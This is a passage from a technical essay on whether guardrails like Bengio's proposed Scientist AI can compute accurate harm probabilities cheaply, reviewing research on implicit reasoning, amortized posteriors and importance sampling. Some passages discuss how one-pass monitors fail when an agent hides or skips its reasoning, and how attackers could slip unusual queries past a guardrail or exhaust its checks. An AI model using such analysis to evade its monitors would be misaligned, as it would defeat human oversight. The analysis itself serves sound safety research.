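A defender of Scientist AI could object that the wiring diagram was part of the query. Scientist AI would have one world model, which it could study for as long as its developers liked, and only the questions about it would vary. Marco Cadoli, Francesco Donini, Paolo Liberatore and Marco Schaerf analysed this situation in *Preprocessing of Intractable Problems* (2002). They split a problem into a fixed part, known in advance, and a varying part that arrives later. Preprocessing the fixed part may take any amount of time, but the result must have polynomial size.

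Some hard problems become easy this way. If the only possible queries are whether each of 300 facts follows from a body of knowledge, one can compute all 300 answers in advance and store them. Problems with richer queries can stay hard. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are 32,480 different conditions of the form "at least one of these three holds", where each of the three is a fact or its negation. One fixed world model can contain all of them, each with its own switch. A query turns on some of the switches, and the task is to decide whether any state of the world satisfies all the selected conditions. Every satisfiability problem of this form over the 30 facts can be posed as such a query, so fixing the world model in advance does not make the queries easier.

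How much this matters depends on which queries people ask. The lock puzzle combines exact wiring with evidence that occurs less than once in a billion tries, and few everyday questions look like that. Engineers regularly solve satisfiability problems with many thousands of variables because the problems have structure that a program can exploit, and a neural network might learn to exploit it too. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 assumption was also about the share of queries with a large error, and that share can shrink toward zero even if a network fails on every lock puzzle. The strong form of the claim, which also covers rare queries, is harder to defend because cryptographers can deliberately produce hard questions in seconds. A public key normally determines its private key, so an ideal posterior would put all its probability on that private key, but the system is secure only if nobody can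 find the key quickly. Someone trying to get past a guardrail could use the same tools to hide what a file contains.

### Training the written steps away

Models currently use written reasoning to answer many queries that fall between the easy and the impossible ones. Several groups have tried to move that reasoning into the weights.

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) trained models to work without written reasoning steps by removing the steps gradually. To multiply 12 by 34, a model first learns to write the intermediate products 48 and 360 and then the answer, 408. Training then continues with the first token of the working deleted, then the first two, and so on until only the question and the answer remain. GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with 99 per cent accuracy. The same model trained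 only on questions and answers got none of the nine-digit problems right and only 29 per cent of the four-digit ones. Omitting the working, which was about 246 tokens long, made the model 11 times faster.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) had used a more complicated method than gradual deletion, in which an extra network learned to predict the internal states of a teacher model that wrote out its steps. With GPT-2 Small, this method reached 10 per cent accuracy on five-digit numbers, while gradual deletion reached 95 per cent.

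The results were weaker on GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren. Each figure below is the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Trained on answers only | Steps trained away | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17 | 35 | 44 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

A typical word problem took only about 20 tokens of written reasoning, less than a tenth of what the model had learned to skip in nine-digit multiplication. The length of the reasoning therefore doesn't determine whether training can replace it. The reasoning for word problems may have been harder to replace because each problem needs its own sequence of operations, while multiplication follows the same procedure every time.

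Multiplication also isn't serial in the sense of either theory, since fixed-depth circuits can do it. Weights for a one-pass solution exist, but ordinary training fails to find them. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that a model trained the ordinary way failed, while one trained by gradually deleting the written steps succeeded. It also notes that far larger models fail at four-digit multiplication even after training on it. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* offers a theoretical reason. For tasks such as parity, where the model must say whether a string contains an odd number of ones, written steps reduce the amount of training data needed from exponential to polynomial, and this reduction remains when training later removes the steps. This is encouraging for amortized inference, because a model can need a chain of thought to learn a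 skill and then use the skill without one.

With this method, GPT-2 Small could not learn to do 11-digit multiplication without writing out any working. Its accuracy was zero when all the working was removed. Stopping the removal partway gave a model that wrote some of its working, got over 70 per cent right, and ran four times as fast as one that wrote all of it.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a much larger model, Llama-2-70B-chat, and needed no correct answers to train on. They had the model answer each question several times by a slow method, kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed, and trained it to give those answers directly. One task was to join the last letters of a few words. The model got 30 per cent right when answering directly and 44.5 per cent with the slow method, which was to rephrase the question first. After distillation,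 it got 98 per cent right when answering directly. Filtering by majority vote accounted for only part of the gain, since the model still reached 87.5 per cent without it.

In another task, the model had to say which way up a coin was after each of several people had either flipped it or left it alone. Distillation kept nearly all of the benefit, with 75.7 per cent correct against 77.2 for the slow method and 56.1 for direct answers, and it halved the number of tokens. Distillation also worked for ignoring a user's biased hints and for grading other models' responses, but it failed for complex mathematics that needs a chain of thought. All the successful tasks were narrow, with questions that closely resembled each other. The distilled models also still wrote a few dozen tokens, so they were quicker but weren't answering in a single pass.

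The result of slow reasoning can be stored in a program as well as in a neural network. *Program Distillation* (2026) has language models write programs that then run without any model. Such a program can loop as many times as a problem requires, which avoids the fixed-depth limit, and it takes far less computation than a forward pass. However, it can only answer the questions it was written to answer.

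### What models answer without writing anything

Large language models have been getting better at reasoning without writing out steps, even though developers don't usually train them to do it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, measured this in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* with questions that chain several facts. An example with two links, or hops, is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86, and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt required an immediate answer and chose facts unlikely to appear together in the training data.

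| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The two-hop score rose sixfold in less than three years, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao had predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts this way. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 got it right in all 128 attempts.

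With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Models were also better at adding up several separate facts than at following a chain of the same number of facts, as expected if they lack sequential steps. This is probably because the network must finish the first lookup early enough to leave layers for the next one. Greenblatt cautions that Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so hidden reasoning may have inflated its scores, though the workaround for this may also have lowered them. Stronger models released since then probably score higher.

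Greenblatt obtained the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 by adding filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after each question. This raised Gemini's score from 46 to 60 per cent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop questions. Filler gives the network more positions to compute at, but the model doesn't choose its content, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. It therefore adds test-time compute without adding sequential steps, and it evidently helps with questions that a single pass is nearly deep enough to answer.

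Recalling the facts is part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables of all the relevant facts, it followed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75 per cent of the time. Smaller models can't reliably follow even two hops when given the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested a question made of seven short sentences, which give three people's birth years, link three others to them as born in the same year, and ask when one of those others was born. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, mostly did no better than guessing among the three years. Ordinary transformers of that size got about 50 per cent right, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training such a model takes about 5 × 10^22 operations, and that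 much training produced only the first sign of an ability to take a second step.

He and colleagues measured how much accuracy open reasoning models lose in mathematics without their chains of thought. After the models wrote out their reasoning, the researchers replaced it with filler and forced an answer. On MATH-500, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, and the models still solved between 13 and 33 per cent of problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points. The largest model solved the most problems without its chain, but the number of problems that required a chain did not fall with model size, because larger models also solved more problems in total. The theorem doesn't imply that these losses are permanent, since nobody knows how much competition mathematics a single forward pass could solve. The models had also learned to rely on their chains, and a model trained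 to answer immediately would probably lose less.

### Old questions, new questions and the HAWK attack

Models can now do more without writing, but they also write more than before on the hardest problems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Several copies of Claude Mythos Preview, working together with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a symmetry in the scheme that halves its effective key size. For the smallest version, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use.

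The same model also improved the best known attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, when it is weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds. This again took about $100,000, and about a billion output tokens. Each token required a forward pass, though many of the passes ran in parallel.

The early AES runs are the closest thing here to a comparison between a quick judgement and a long computation. They ended with messages from Claude that there was nothing easy to find in such a thoroughly studied cipher. That was a sensible summary of its training data, and its estimate of the probability of an improved attack would presumably have been low. Showing that an improvement existed took several more days and prompts telling the model to look for something new.

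The two trends can be reconciled if training reduces the compute needed to answer old questions and people use the saved compute on questions that models couldn't answer before. Yu and colleagues recommend this division of labour, and expect future systems to distil the tasks they have mastered and keep slow reasoning for those they can't yet do well. The HAWK result is consistent with this. Now that the attack is public, a model trained on the paper could identify HAWK's weakness in one pass, and nobody needs to spend $100,000 to rediscover it. On this view, the growth in test-time compute isn't evidence against amortized inference, because the total would rise even if each question took less compute every year.

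Training can store a discovery or a method, but it can't always store the result of applying the method to a new input, so some problems still take a lot of computation each time. Anthropic's model had to find the symmetry only once, yet an attacker still has to do 2^38 steps for each new key of the smallest size, and larger keys remain impractical to attack. Similarly, on a smaller scale, a model that has mastered the die puzzle still needs to write out its steps for each new list of rotations once the list is long enough.

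A guardrail would receive both sorts of question. He and his colleagues discuss Jev, a model announced in September 2026 that returns probabilities for all possible answers in one pass and whose listed uses include guardrails. They expect one pass to be enough for the decisions Jev is meant for, such as sorting and routing requests. Checking the work of an agent that reasons at length is harder. By their analysis, a one-pass monitor can check a written chain of reasoning if each step follows simply from earlier ones, because it can examine all the steps in parallel. If the agent shows only its conclusion or skips the difficult part, the monitor would have to solve the problem itself in one pass.

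Checking can be slow even when the full reasoning is available. Anthropic's researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it, but the AES attack is far too large to run. The model found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

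## Networks trained to output posteriors, with and without extra computation per query

Researchers judge a posterior network by the accuracy of the whole probability distribution it outputs, whereas they judge a chess network by its moves and a mathematics model by its final answers. Statisticians, physicists and chemists train posterior networks on problems where a slower method can also find the posterior, so they can measure the network's error and how much the error shrinks with extra computation on each query.

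### The amortization gap

*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) separated the error that amortization causes from the error that would exist without it. A variational autoencoder generates images from a short list of hidden numbers, z. For a given image x, the posterior p(z | x) describes which hidden numbers probably produced it. An inference network takes the image as input and outputs an approximation of this posterior, q. In the simplest case, q is a separate bell curve for each hidden number, so the network only outputs the centre and width of each curve.

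The usual measure of the error in q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(z) / p(z | x)) over samples from q. It is zero if q equals the posterior and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and an error of 1 nat means the samples are typically about 2.7 times as probable under q as under the posterior.

The posterior contains the unknown normalizing constant p(x), so nobody can compute this divergence directly. But p(x, z) = p(x) × p(z | x), and substituting this gives

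log p(x) = L[q] + KL(q, posterior)

where L[q] is the average of log(p(x, z) / q(z)) over samples from q, which is easy to estimate. Since log p(x) doesn't depend on q, anything that raises L[q] lowers the divergence by the same amount. Training adjusts the inference network's weights to raise L[q] on average over all the training images.

Now let q* be the set of bell curves that fits one particular image best. Then

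log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

The left side is the total error. The term log p(x) − L[q*] is the error of the approximating family, which remains even with the best possible curves. This happens, for instance, when the posterior has two peaks, because a bell curve has only one. The term L[q*] − L[q] is the amortization gap, which arises because one network has to produce the curves for every image using the same weights.

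Cremer and colleagues estimated log p(x) with long sampling runs and found q* by optimizing the curves for each image separately. The table gives their results in nats.

| Images | Error of the family | Amortization gap | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| Simplified photographs (CIFAR) | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

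Optimizing for each image removes the amortization gap, and that column therefore also shows how much per-query refinement helped. Refinement removed about half of the error on digits and 72 per cent on photographs, but it took at least a thousand optimization steps per image, whereas the network needs one forward pass.

More training compute can narrow the gap. A larger inference network reduced it from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on clothing images and from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on digits. But *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly flexible inference network fits its training images at the expense of new ones, and that limiting its capacity can help. The figures from Cremer and colleagues all come from training images, so the gaps on new images are probably larger.

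They may also understate the bell curves' error, because the image generator trains together with the inference network and learns to produce posteriors that the network can express. When Cremer and colleagues trained a digit model with a more flexible family, the best bell curves fell about 25 nats short of that model's posterior, compared with 1.43 nats for the model trained with bell curves. A small measured error can therefore mean that the model has become easier to invert. *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference* (2019) raises the related concern that a large amortization gap pulls the generator's training away from the best fit to the data.

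### Starting from the network's answer

*A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) describes semi-amortized inference, which starts with the network's output and optimizes it for the individual query. For an image, the program takes the network's bell curves, calculates which small changes to their centres and widths would raise L[q], makes those changes and repeats. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) lists this among the ways to reduce the amortization gap, and recommends richer families for the rest of the error.

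An iterative method also uses a network for the later steps. The network takes its previous estimate as an extra input and returns a better one, so each round requires another forward pass. Both methods can close the amortization gap, but neither can do better than the best member of the approximating family.

### Repairing the network's samples with weights

Importance sampling can correct both kinds of error. The network proposes samples, and each sample gets a weight

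w = prior × likelihood / probability with which the network proposed it

so that samples the network proposes too often count for less. Take the three theories from the GFlowNet example, with scores (prior times likelihood) of 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001 and posterior probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Suppose that a poorly trained network proposes them 40, 30 and 30 per cent of the time. Their weights are 0.006/0.4 = 0.015, 0.003/0.3 = 0.010 and 0.001/0.3 = 0.0033. In 1,000 proposals, the total weights are then 6, 3 and 1, which restores the correct proportions. The average weight is 0.01, the normalizing constant.

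The correction makes the samples less informative, because a few heavy ones dominate the result. The number of exact posterior draws that would be equally informative is roughly

effective samples = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example this comes to 811 out of 1,000, a sampling efficiency of 81 per cent. At an efficiency of 10 per cent, one effective sample takes about ten proposals and ten evaluations of prior times likelihood. Estimating a probability near 50 per cent to within about one percentage point takes 2,500 effective samples, which at that efficiency would take 25,000 proposals and 25,000 evaluations.

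Weighting cannot restore a theory that the network never proposes. If the network proposed only the first two theories, in a ratio of two to one, each would get a weight of 0.009, and the efficiency would be 100 per cent even though the third theory was missing.

The training objective affects how likely this is. L[q] averages over the network's own samples, so dropping the third theory would worsen it by only about 0.1 nats. For networks trained on simulations, the penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the true cause, which is 0.7 for a probability of one half and 13.8 for one in a million. Such networks tend to spread their proposals too widely, which the weights can correct.

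### Black-hole mergers in an hour

In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) used this method on gravitational-wave signals from merging black holes. The posterior for one signal covers 15 quantities, including the black holes' masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. The network, DINGO, learns from simulated signals, as the network in the lawn example learned from simulated mornings. To weight a proposal, the program has to simulate the signal that the proposal's 15 values would produce and compare it with the data.

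| | Faster signal model | More detailed signal model |
|---|---|---|
| DINGO alone | under a minute | under a minute |
| DINGO with 100,000 weighted proposals | under an hour | about 10 hours |
| Standard sampler | about a week | several months |
| Median efficiency over 42 mergers | 10.9% | 4.4% |

These times exclude DINGO's training. Part of the speedup comes from parallel hardware, since independent proposals can run on 64 processor cores at once, while each step of an MCMC chain depends on the previous one. But the weighted proposals were also about a hundred times as efficient as those of a standard sampler.

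For a merger detected in October 2015, DINGO's estimates of single quantities differed from those of a standard sampler by an average of 0.009 nats on a measure related to the KL divergence. Weighting reduced this to 0.0007. A second standard sampler differed from the first by 0.0011, so the weighted estimates agreed with the first sampler at least as well as the two standard samplers agreed with each other.

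DINGO itself is iterative. Each pass uses the previous pass's rough estimates of when the signal reached the detectors, and most signals need about 30 passes. Dax and colleagues also trained a version that answers in a single pass. On GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected, the single-pass network had an efficiency of 1.48 per cent and the iterative one 28.8 per cent. The single-pass network therefore needed about 68 signal simulations per effective sample, and the iterative one between three and four. Dax and colleagues attribute the difference to physical symmetries, which the iterative network can use because it has an estimate of when the signal arrived. The extra passes made these symmetries usable, so the gain isn't simply a return on more computation.

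Efficiency varied from over 30 per cent to nearly zero, and many of the lowest values were for signals with data problems, such as a burst of detector noise. Dax and colleagues also made a fake signal by adjusting random noise until the single-pass network gave almost the same posterior as for GW150914. The efficiency was 0.006 per cent for the fake, compared with 1.48 per cent for the real signal, so the importance weights could be used to tell them apart.

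A guardrail would benefit greatly from such a check, but the check needs a likelihood calculated independently of the network. Physicists can calculate one from models of merging black holes and measurements of detector noise. Scientist AI would have no such likelihood, so if its inference machine was wrong about a theory, the weights could repeat the mistake, as KataGo's search did with the ring. In any case, the slower mode Bengio and colleagues define in their 2026 paper doesn't use weights of this kind.

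### Slower methods for the doubtful cases

If most queries are easy, a system can save its slow methods for the hard ones. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) built and timed such a system in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*. It accepts the network's posterior unless the dataset is more unusual than 95 per cent of the simulations that the network trained on. In that case, it applies importance weights to the network's samples. If a few weights dominate, it runs MCMC starting from those samples.

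Li and colleagues tried this on four problems. Two used simulated data (extreme values and yes-or-no outcomes), and two used data from real experiments, one on perception in mice and one on how quickly people made decisions in an online test. The table shows how many datasets the system finished at each stage and the total time in minutes, including training. The time for running MCMC on every dataset is an estimate.

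| Problem | Datasets | Network alone | With weights | MCMC | Unresolved | Time | MCMC for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Mouse perception | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

This is strong evidence for the weak form of the claim, because the network saved a great deal of time even with its training included. A few hard cases took most of the remaining time. In the decision problem, the 4.5 per cent of datasets that reached the MCMC stage took 80 per cent of the total time. Across all four problems, such datasets took between 70 and 80 per cent. The average computation per query therefore depends mainly on how often hard queries come up.

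That frequency rises when the queries stop resembling the training data. For the yes-or-no problem, Li and colleagues drew the test data from the same distribution as the training data, and the first test flagged 4.8 per cent of it, about the rate it is designed to flag. For the extreme-value problem, they deliberately drew the test data from a distribution twice as wide, and the test flagged 48 per cent. An attacker's unusual queries to a guardrail would either get past the test or use up the budget for slow checks.

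One weakness of the test is that it measures how unusual the data are, not how good the posterior is. The posteriors it accepted were generally good, but less accurate than those from weighting or MCMC. Li and colleagues suggest putting every dataset through the weighting stage when accuracy matters most. They also found that in two of the four problems, MCMC chains converged faster when started from rejected samples than from random points.

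### A language model that samples its reasoning

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, brought posterior sampling to text. Bengio is one of the authors. They treat a chain of thought Z as a hidden cause that links a question X to its answer Y. Its posterior is

p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / (sum of p(XZ′Y) over every possible chain Z′)

where p is the probability that a language model gives to the whole text. One forward pass is enough to compute the numerator for a given chain, but the sum runs over every text that the model could write. Hu and colleagues therefore used the GFlowNet method to fine-tune a copy of the model until it wrote each chain with a probability roughly proportional to p(XZY).

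The first experiment used a target that is easy to specify, the uniform distribution over whole numbers from 0 to 100. Before GFlowNet training, the model strongly preferred some numbers, and its KL divergence from the target was 3.37 nats. GFlowNet training reduced this to about 0.0001. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to give valid numbers but left its preferences in place, because every valid number earned the same reward.

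The main test was addition and subtraction with a calculator that accepts only two numbers at a time, so the model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), had to plan the steps. It trained on 1,000 problems with answers and 50 worked solutions, all with three or four numbers, so problems with five numbers were new to it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers (new) |
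|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The posterior sampler did far better than the alternatives, including on problems longer than those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning did badly because the base model gave high scores to some nonsensical chains, and maximizing the score produced them. Sampling in proportion to the score spreads the probability over many chains, so a single nonsensical chain with a high score does less harm. Accuracy still fell by more than half between problems with three numbers and problems with five. Accuracy also doesn't measure how close the sampler came to the posterior, since a model can get the right answer while sampling chains in the wrong proportions.

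In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL to continue a text by sampling sentences from a sharpened distribution, the kind that Karan and Du later sampled with a Markov chain. Eight samples from the trained model included sentences about as probable as the best that diverse beam search found with five times the computation, and the samples were more varied. *Proof Flow* (2024), which applies the same method to formal proofs, points out that training can do the work of Monte Carlo sampling in advance and also reduce the computation needed for further search.

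The trained models also benefited from several samples. To decide whether a film review stated facts or opinions, the model wrote ten short rationales and took a majority vote. With ten labelled examples to learn from, it classified 71 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 64 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly more accurate, at 90 per cent compared with 88. Hu and colleagues caution that their method improves a model's inference but not its knowledge, so it doesn't address hallucination or poor calibration.

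### Against Monte Carlo, with training included

A fair comparison with MCMC has to count the computation that went into training. On that basis the results conflict.

The most favourable results come from Falet, Lee and colleagues (2023) in *Delta-AI*, another paper from Bengio's group. They trained networks to sample from grids and ladders of yes-or-no variables in which each variable interacts only with its neighbours. Changing one variable then affects only a few terms of the total score. The training step compares that change in score with the change in the network's probabilities, so it doesn't have to fill in the rest of the grid. Training took less time than 10,000 Markov chains running in parallel needed to reach the target distribution, so the network saved time even if it answered only one query.

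Two choices favored the method. Falet and colleagues tested it on targets with sharp, separate peaks, which are hard for a chain that changes one variable at a time, and compared it only with chains of roughly that kind. They also told the network which variables interact, information that a system learning how the world works would have to discover.

He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *No Trick, No Treat*, compared neural samplers with a stronger baseline, parallel tempering. This method runs several chains at once on the target distribution and flattened versions of it. Chains on the flattened versions move easily between peaks, and swapping states between chains helps the others reach those peaks too. On a mixture of 40 bell curves, almost all the neural samplers they tested needed several orders of magnitude more evaluations of the target than it took to run parallel tempering and then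 train a network on its samples.

They also found that most of these samplers depend on a component that gives them the gradient of the target, the direction in which its probability rises fastest. With the gradient, a network in early training behaves much like an MCMC chain. Without it, most training methods missed many of the target's peaks. Removing the gradient from one sampler trained with trajectory balance, a standard GFlowNet objective, raised the sampling error from 0.05 to 4.4. When they started the gradient-free network as a copy of a good sampler, the error was 0.015.

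Each of these networks learned a single target, so the experiment doesn't measure the savings from sharing one network among many queries, but it is relevant to how such a network can learn. He, Du and colleagues recommend running MCMC first and training on the results, which is itself a form of amortization. For the posterior over theories, however, MCMC may not be able to supply the samples, and these samplers struggled when learning from scores alone. A pretrained language model might provide the good starting point these samplers needed, as it did for Hu and colleagues, but only if it already gives some probability to the theories that matter.

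*Amortized Sampling with Transferable Normalizing Flows* (Tan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) tests a network that does share its training among queries. Each query is a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, and the answer is the distribution of shapes it takes as it moves. A shape's energy determines its probability up to a normalizing constant, so importance weights can be computed. The network, PROSE, has 285 million parameters and was trained on simulations of 21,700 peptides with two to eight amino acids.

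Given a million energy evaluations for one new peptide with four amino acids, PROSE found all four groups of stable shapes, while a conventional simulation found only one. The reference simulation that established the four groups had used five billion evaluations. PROSE also did better than simulation on average over 30 new peptides of that length.

These budgets leave out the training. The simulations for the training data covered 4.3 milliseconds of molecular motion, or about 4.3 trillion steps, equivalent to 870 reference simulations. Training the network took about 1,900 more hours on H100 chips. A laboratory with a dozen peptides to study would do better to simulate them, while one with 10,000 would save a lot of computation if PROSE were accurate enough for its purposes.

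The network was less accurate on longer peptides. Sampling efficiency was 19 per cent for two amino acids, 7 per cent for four and 1.1 per cent for eight, so an effective sample took about 5, 14 and 91 proposals respectively. There are only 400 possible peptides with two amino acids, half of which were in the training set, but 25.6 billion with eight. Amortization could therefore help most with long peptides, where this network was least efficient.

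Extra computation on each peptide helped up to a point. For peptides of four amino acids, increasing the number of weighted samples from 10,000 to 200,000 reduced one measure of the error in shape from 0.75 to 0.61, but increasing it to a million gave no further reduction. Tan and colleagues also refined the network on its own weighted samples for a peptide that was not in its training data. This reduced the error in the energies by 15 per cent for four amino acids and 5 per cent for eight, but barely changed the error in shape.

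### From small problems to large ones

Efficiency should fall as problems grow if a network makes independent errors about different parts of an answer, because the weights for the parts multiply, and so do the efficiencies. If efficiency is 95 per cent on each part, it is 77 per cent for five parts (0.95^5) and 0.6 per cent for 100. For the 300 unstated facts of the lawn example, one effective sample would take about five million proposals. PROSE's efficiency fell by a factor of roughly 1.6 for every amino acid added. To keep the number of proposals per effective sample constant, training has to reduce the error on each part as the number of parts grows.

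All of these tests are small compared with what Bengio and his co-authors propose, as they acknowledge in their 2025 paper. DINGO infers 15 quantities, and Li and colleagues expect training to become difficult beyond about ten. Hu and colleagues had limited resources and used models with at most 6 billion parameters, though they expect their conclusions to hold for larger ones. The 405-billion-parameter model that a small model with search outperformed has nearly 70 times as many parameters as the largest they used.

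A guardrail might avoid part of the problem because it needs only one probability, not a complete description of the world. Dax and colleagues found that DINGO's estimates of single quantities were often accurate even when its efficiency over all 15 together was very low. Errors in the details can cancel out or be irrelevant to the question. But low efficiency would then be a poor warning sign in a large system, because it would appear on almost every query, including those where the probability of harm was right.

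## Whether more computation per query gives better probabilities

A chess search and a best-of-k sampler both use extra computation to find one good answer, often with a verifier to recognize it. A posterior has to assign the right probability to every answer, including those a search would discard. This is the main obstacle to applying results from games and mathematics to Scientist AI, because a method that finds the best answer more often can make those probabilities less accurate.

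Suppose an AI agent asks to delete a folder. Given the evidence, the probability is 70 per cent that the folder is a spare copy and 30 per cent that it is the only copy. A system that draws one explanation from this posterior picks the true one with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 per cent. If it instead draws five explanations and keeps the one with the highest posterior probability, it will return "spare copy" unless all five draws are "only copy", which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. Its accuracy rises to about 70 per cent, the most this evidence allows. But an operator who estimated the risk by counting how often the system returned "only copy" would get 0.24 per cent instead of 30, and a guardrail that blocks actions with a risk above 5 per cent would allow the deletion.

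A better verifier wouldn't help, because both explanations fit the evidence and the correct output would express the uncertainty between them. Selection is still attractive because it can reduce error quickly. In Halder and Pehlevan's linear model, with a perfect judge, the squared error of the selected prediction falls as 1/k², where k is the number of samples, so ten times as many samples reduce it a hundredfold. The squared sampling error of an average falls only as 1/k. But the selected predictions cluster around the judge's estimate, so their spread no longer reflects how much the data left uncertain.

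### Scoring a probability

The penalty used to train the network in the lawn example, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), is also the standard score for forecasts. Forecasters call its average over many questions the Brier score. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

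p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nobody can reduce the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The second is smallest when q equals p, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines this as a rule that gives the perfect forecast the best expected score. For the folder, a forecast of 30 per cent has an expected score of 0.21. The forecast of 0.24 per cent has an expected score of 0.30, worse than always answering 50 per cent, although it came from the more accurate system.

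Calibration measures only how closely forecast probabilities match how often events happen. Researchers usually sort forecasts into ten ranges, compare the average forecast in each range with how often the events happened, and average the differences to get a calibration error. If it rains on 20 per cent of days, a forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but of little use. The Brier score penalizes such forecasts because it also depends on how well they separate events that happen from events that don't. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports these two components separately, as reliability and resolution.

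### What averaging costs

The straightforward way to get a probability from samples is to keep all of them and count. Suppose a system draws n independent scenarios and harm occurs in each with probability p. The share of harmful scenarios is then p on average, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). If this error is to be a fraction e of p itself, then

n = (1 − p) / (p · e²)

Estimating a probability with an error of 10 per cent takes 100 samples if the probability is one half, 9,900 if it is 0.01, and about a million if it is 0.0001. Small probabilities take more samples because only the harmful scenarios carry much information, and they are rare. The two larger samples each contain about a hundred harmful scenarios. With 1,000 samples and a probability of 0.0001, there is a 90 per cent chance that no scenario contains harm, in which case the estimate is zero.

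A guardrail can often accept a rougher estimate. A few hundred samples are enough to show that a risk of 1 per cent is below a limit of 5 per cent. But if the harm is a catastrophe and the limit is one in 10,000, even estimating the risk to within about 50 per cent takes about 40,000 samples.

The Explainer's method usually needs far fewer, because it averages probabilities of harm and no scenario has to end in actual harm. Write g for the Predictor's probability of harm given one sampled set of truth values. The variance of a yes-or-no count splits into two parts:

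p(1 − p) = average of g(1 − g) + variance of g

Averaging g removes the first part of the variance, which counting includes, and leaves only the second. If half of the samples give g = 0.5 per cent and half give 1.5 per cent, the average is 1 per cent, and 25 samples are enough to reach the 10 per cent error that required 9,900 samples by counting. With six evaluations of the Predictor per sample, 25 samples take 150 forward passes.

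The saving is smaller when the risk depends heavily on a rare fact. Suppose harm is impossible unless a certain statement is true, the statement has a probability of 2 per cent, and harm has a probability of one half if it is true. The risk is again 1 per cent, but most samples give g = 0 and the method needs 4,900 of them. The queries a guardrail is meant to handle often involve risks of this kind.

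More samples reduce only the sampling error. If the Predictor were exact, the Explainer's choice of statements wouldn't matter, because the conditional probabilities would always average to the same total. The choice matters because the Predictor is inexact and can miss things the Explainer doesn't mention. Suppose a payroll program reads the folder every month, the true posterior probability of harm is 5 per cent, and the Predictor accounts for payroll only if the Explainer mentions it. If the Explainer never does, every sample has the same omission and the average might settle at 1 per cent. After 25 samples, the sampling error is a tenth of a percentage point and the error from the omission is four points, and even a million samples wouldn't reduce the error from the omission. More samples also wouldn't correct the error if the Explainer did mention payroll but the Predictor gave it too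 low a probability.

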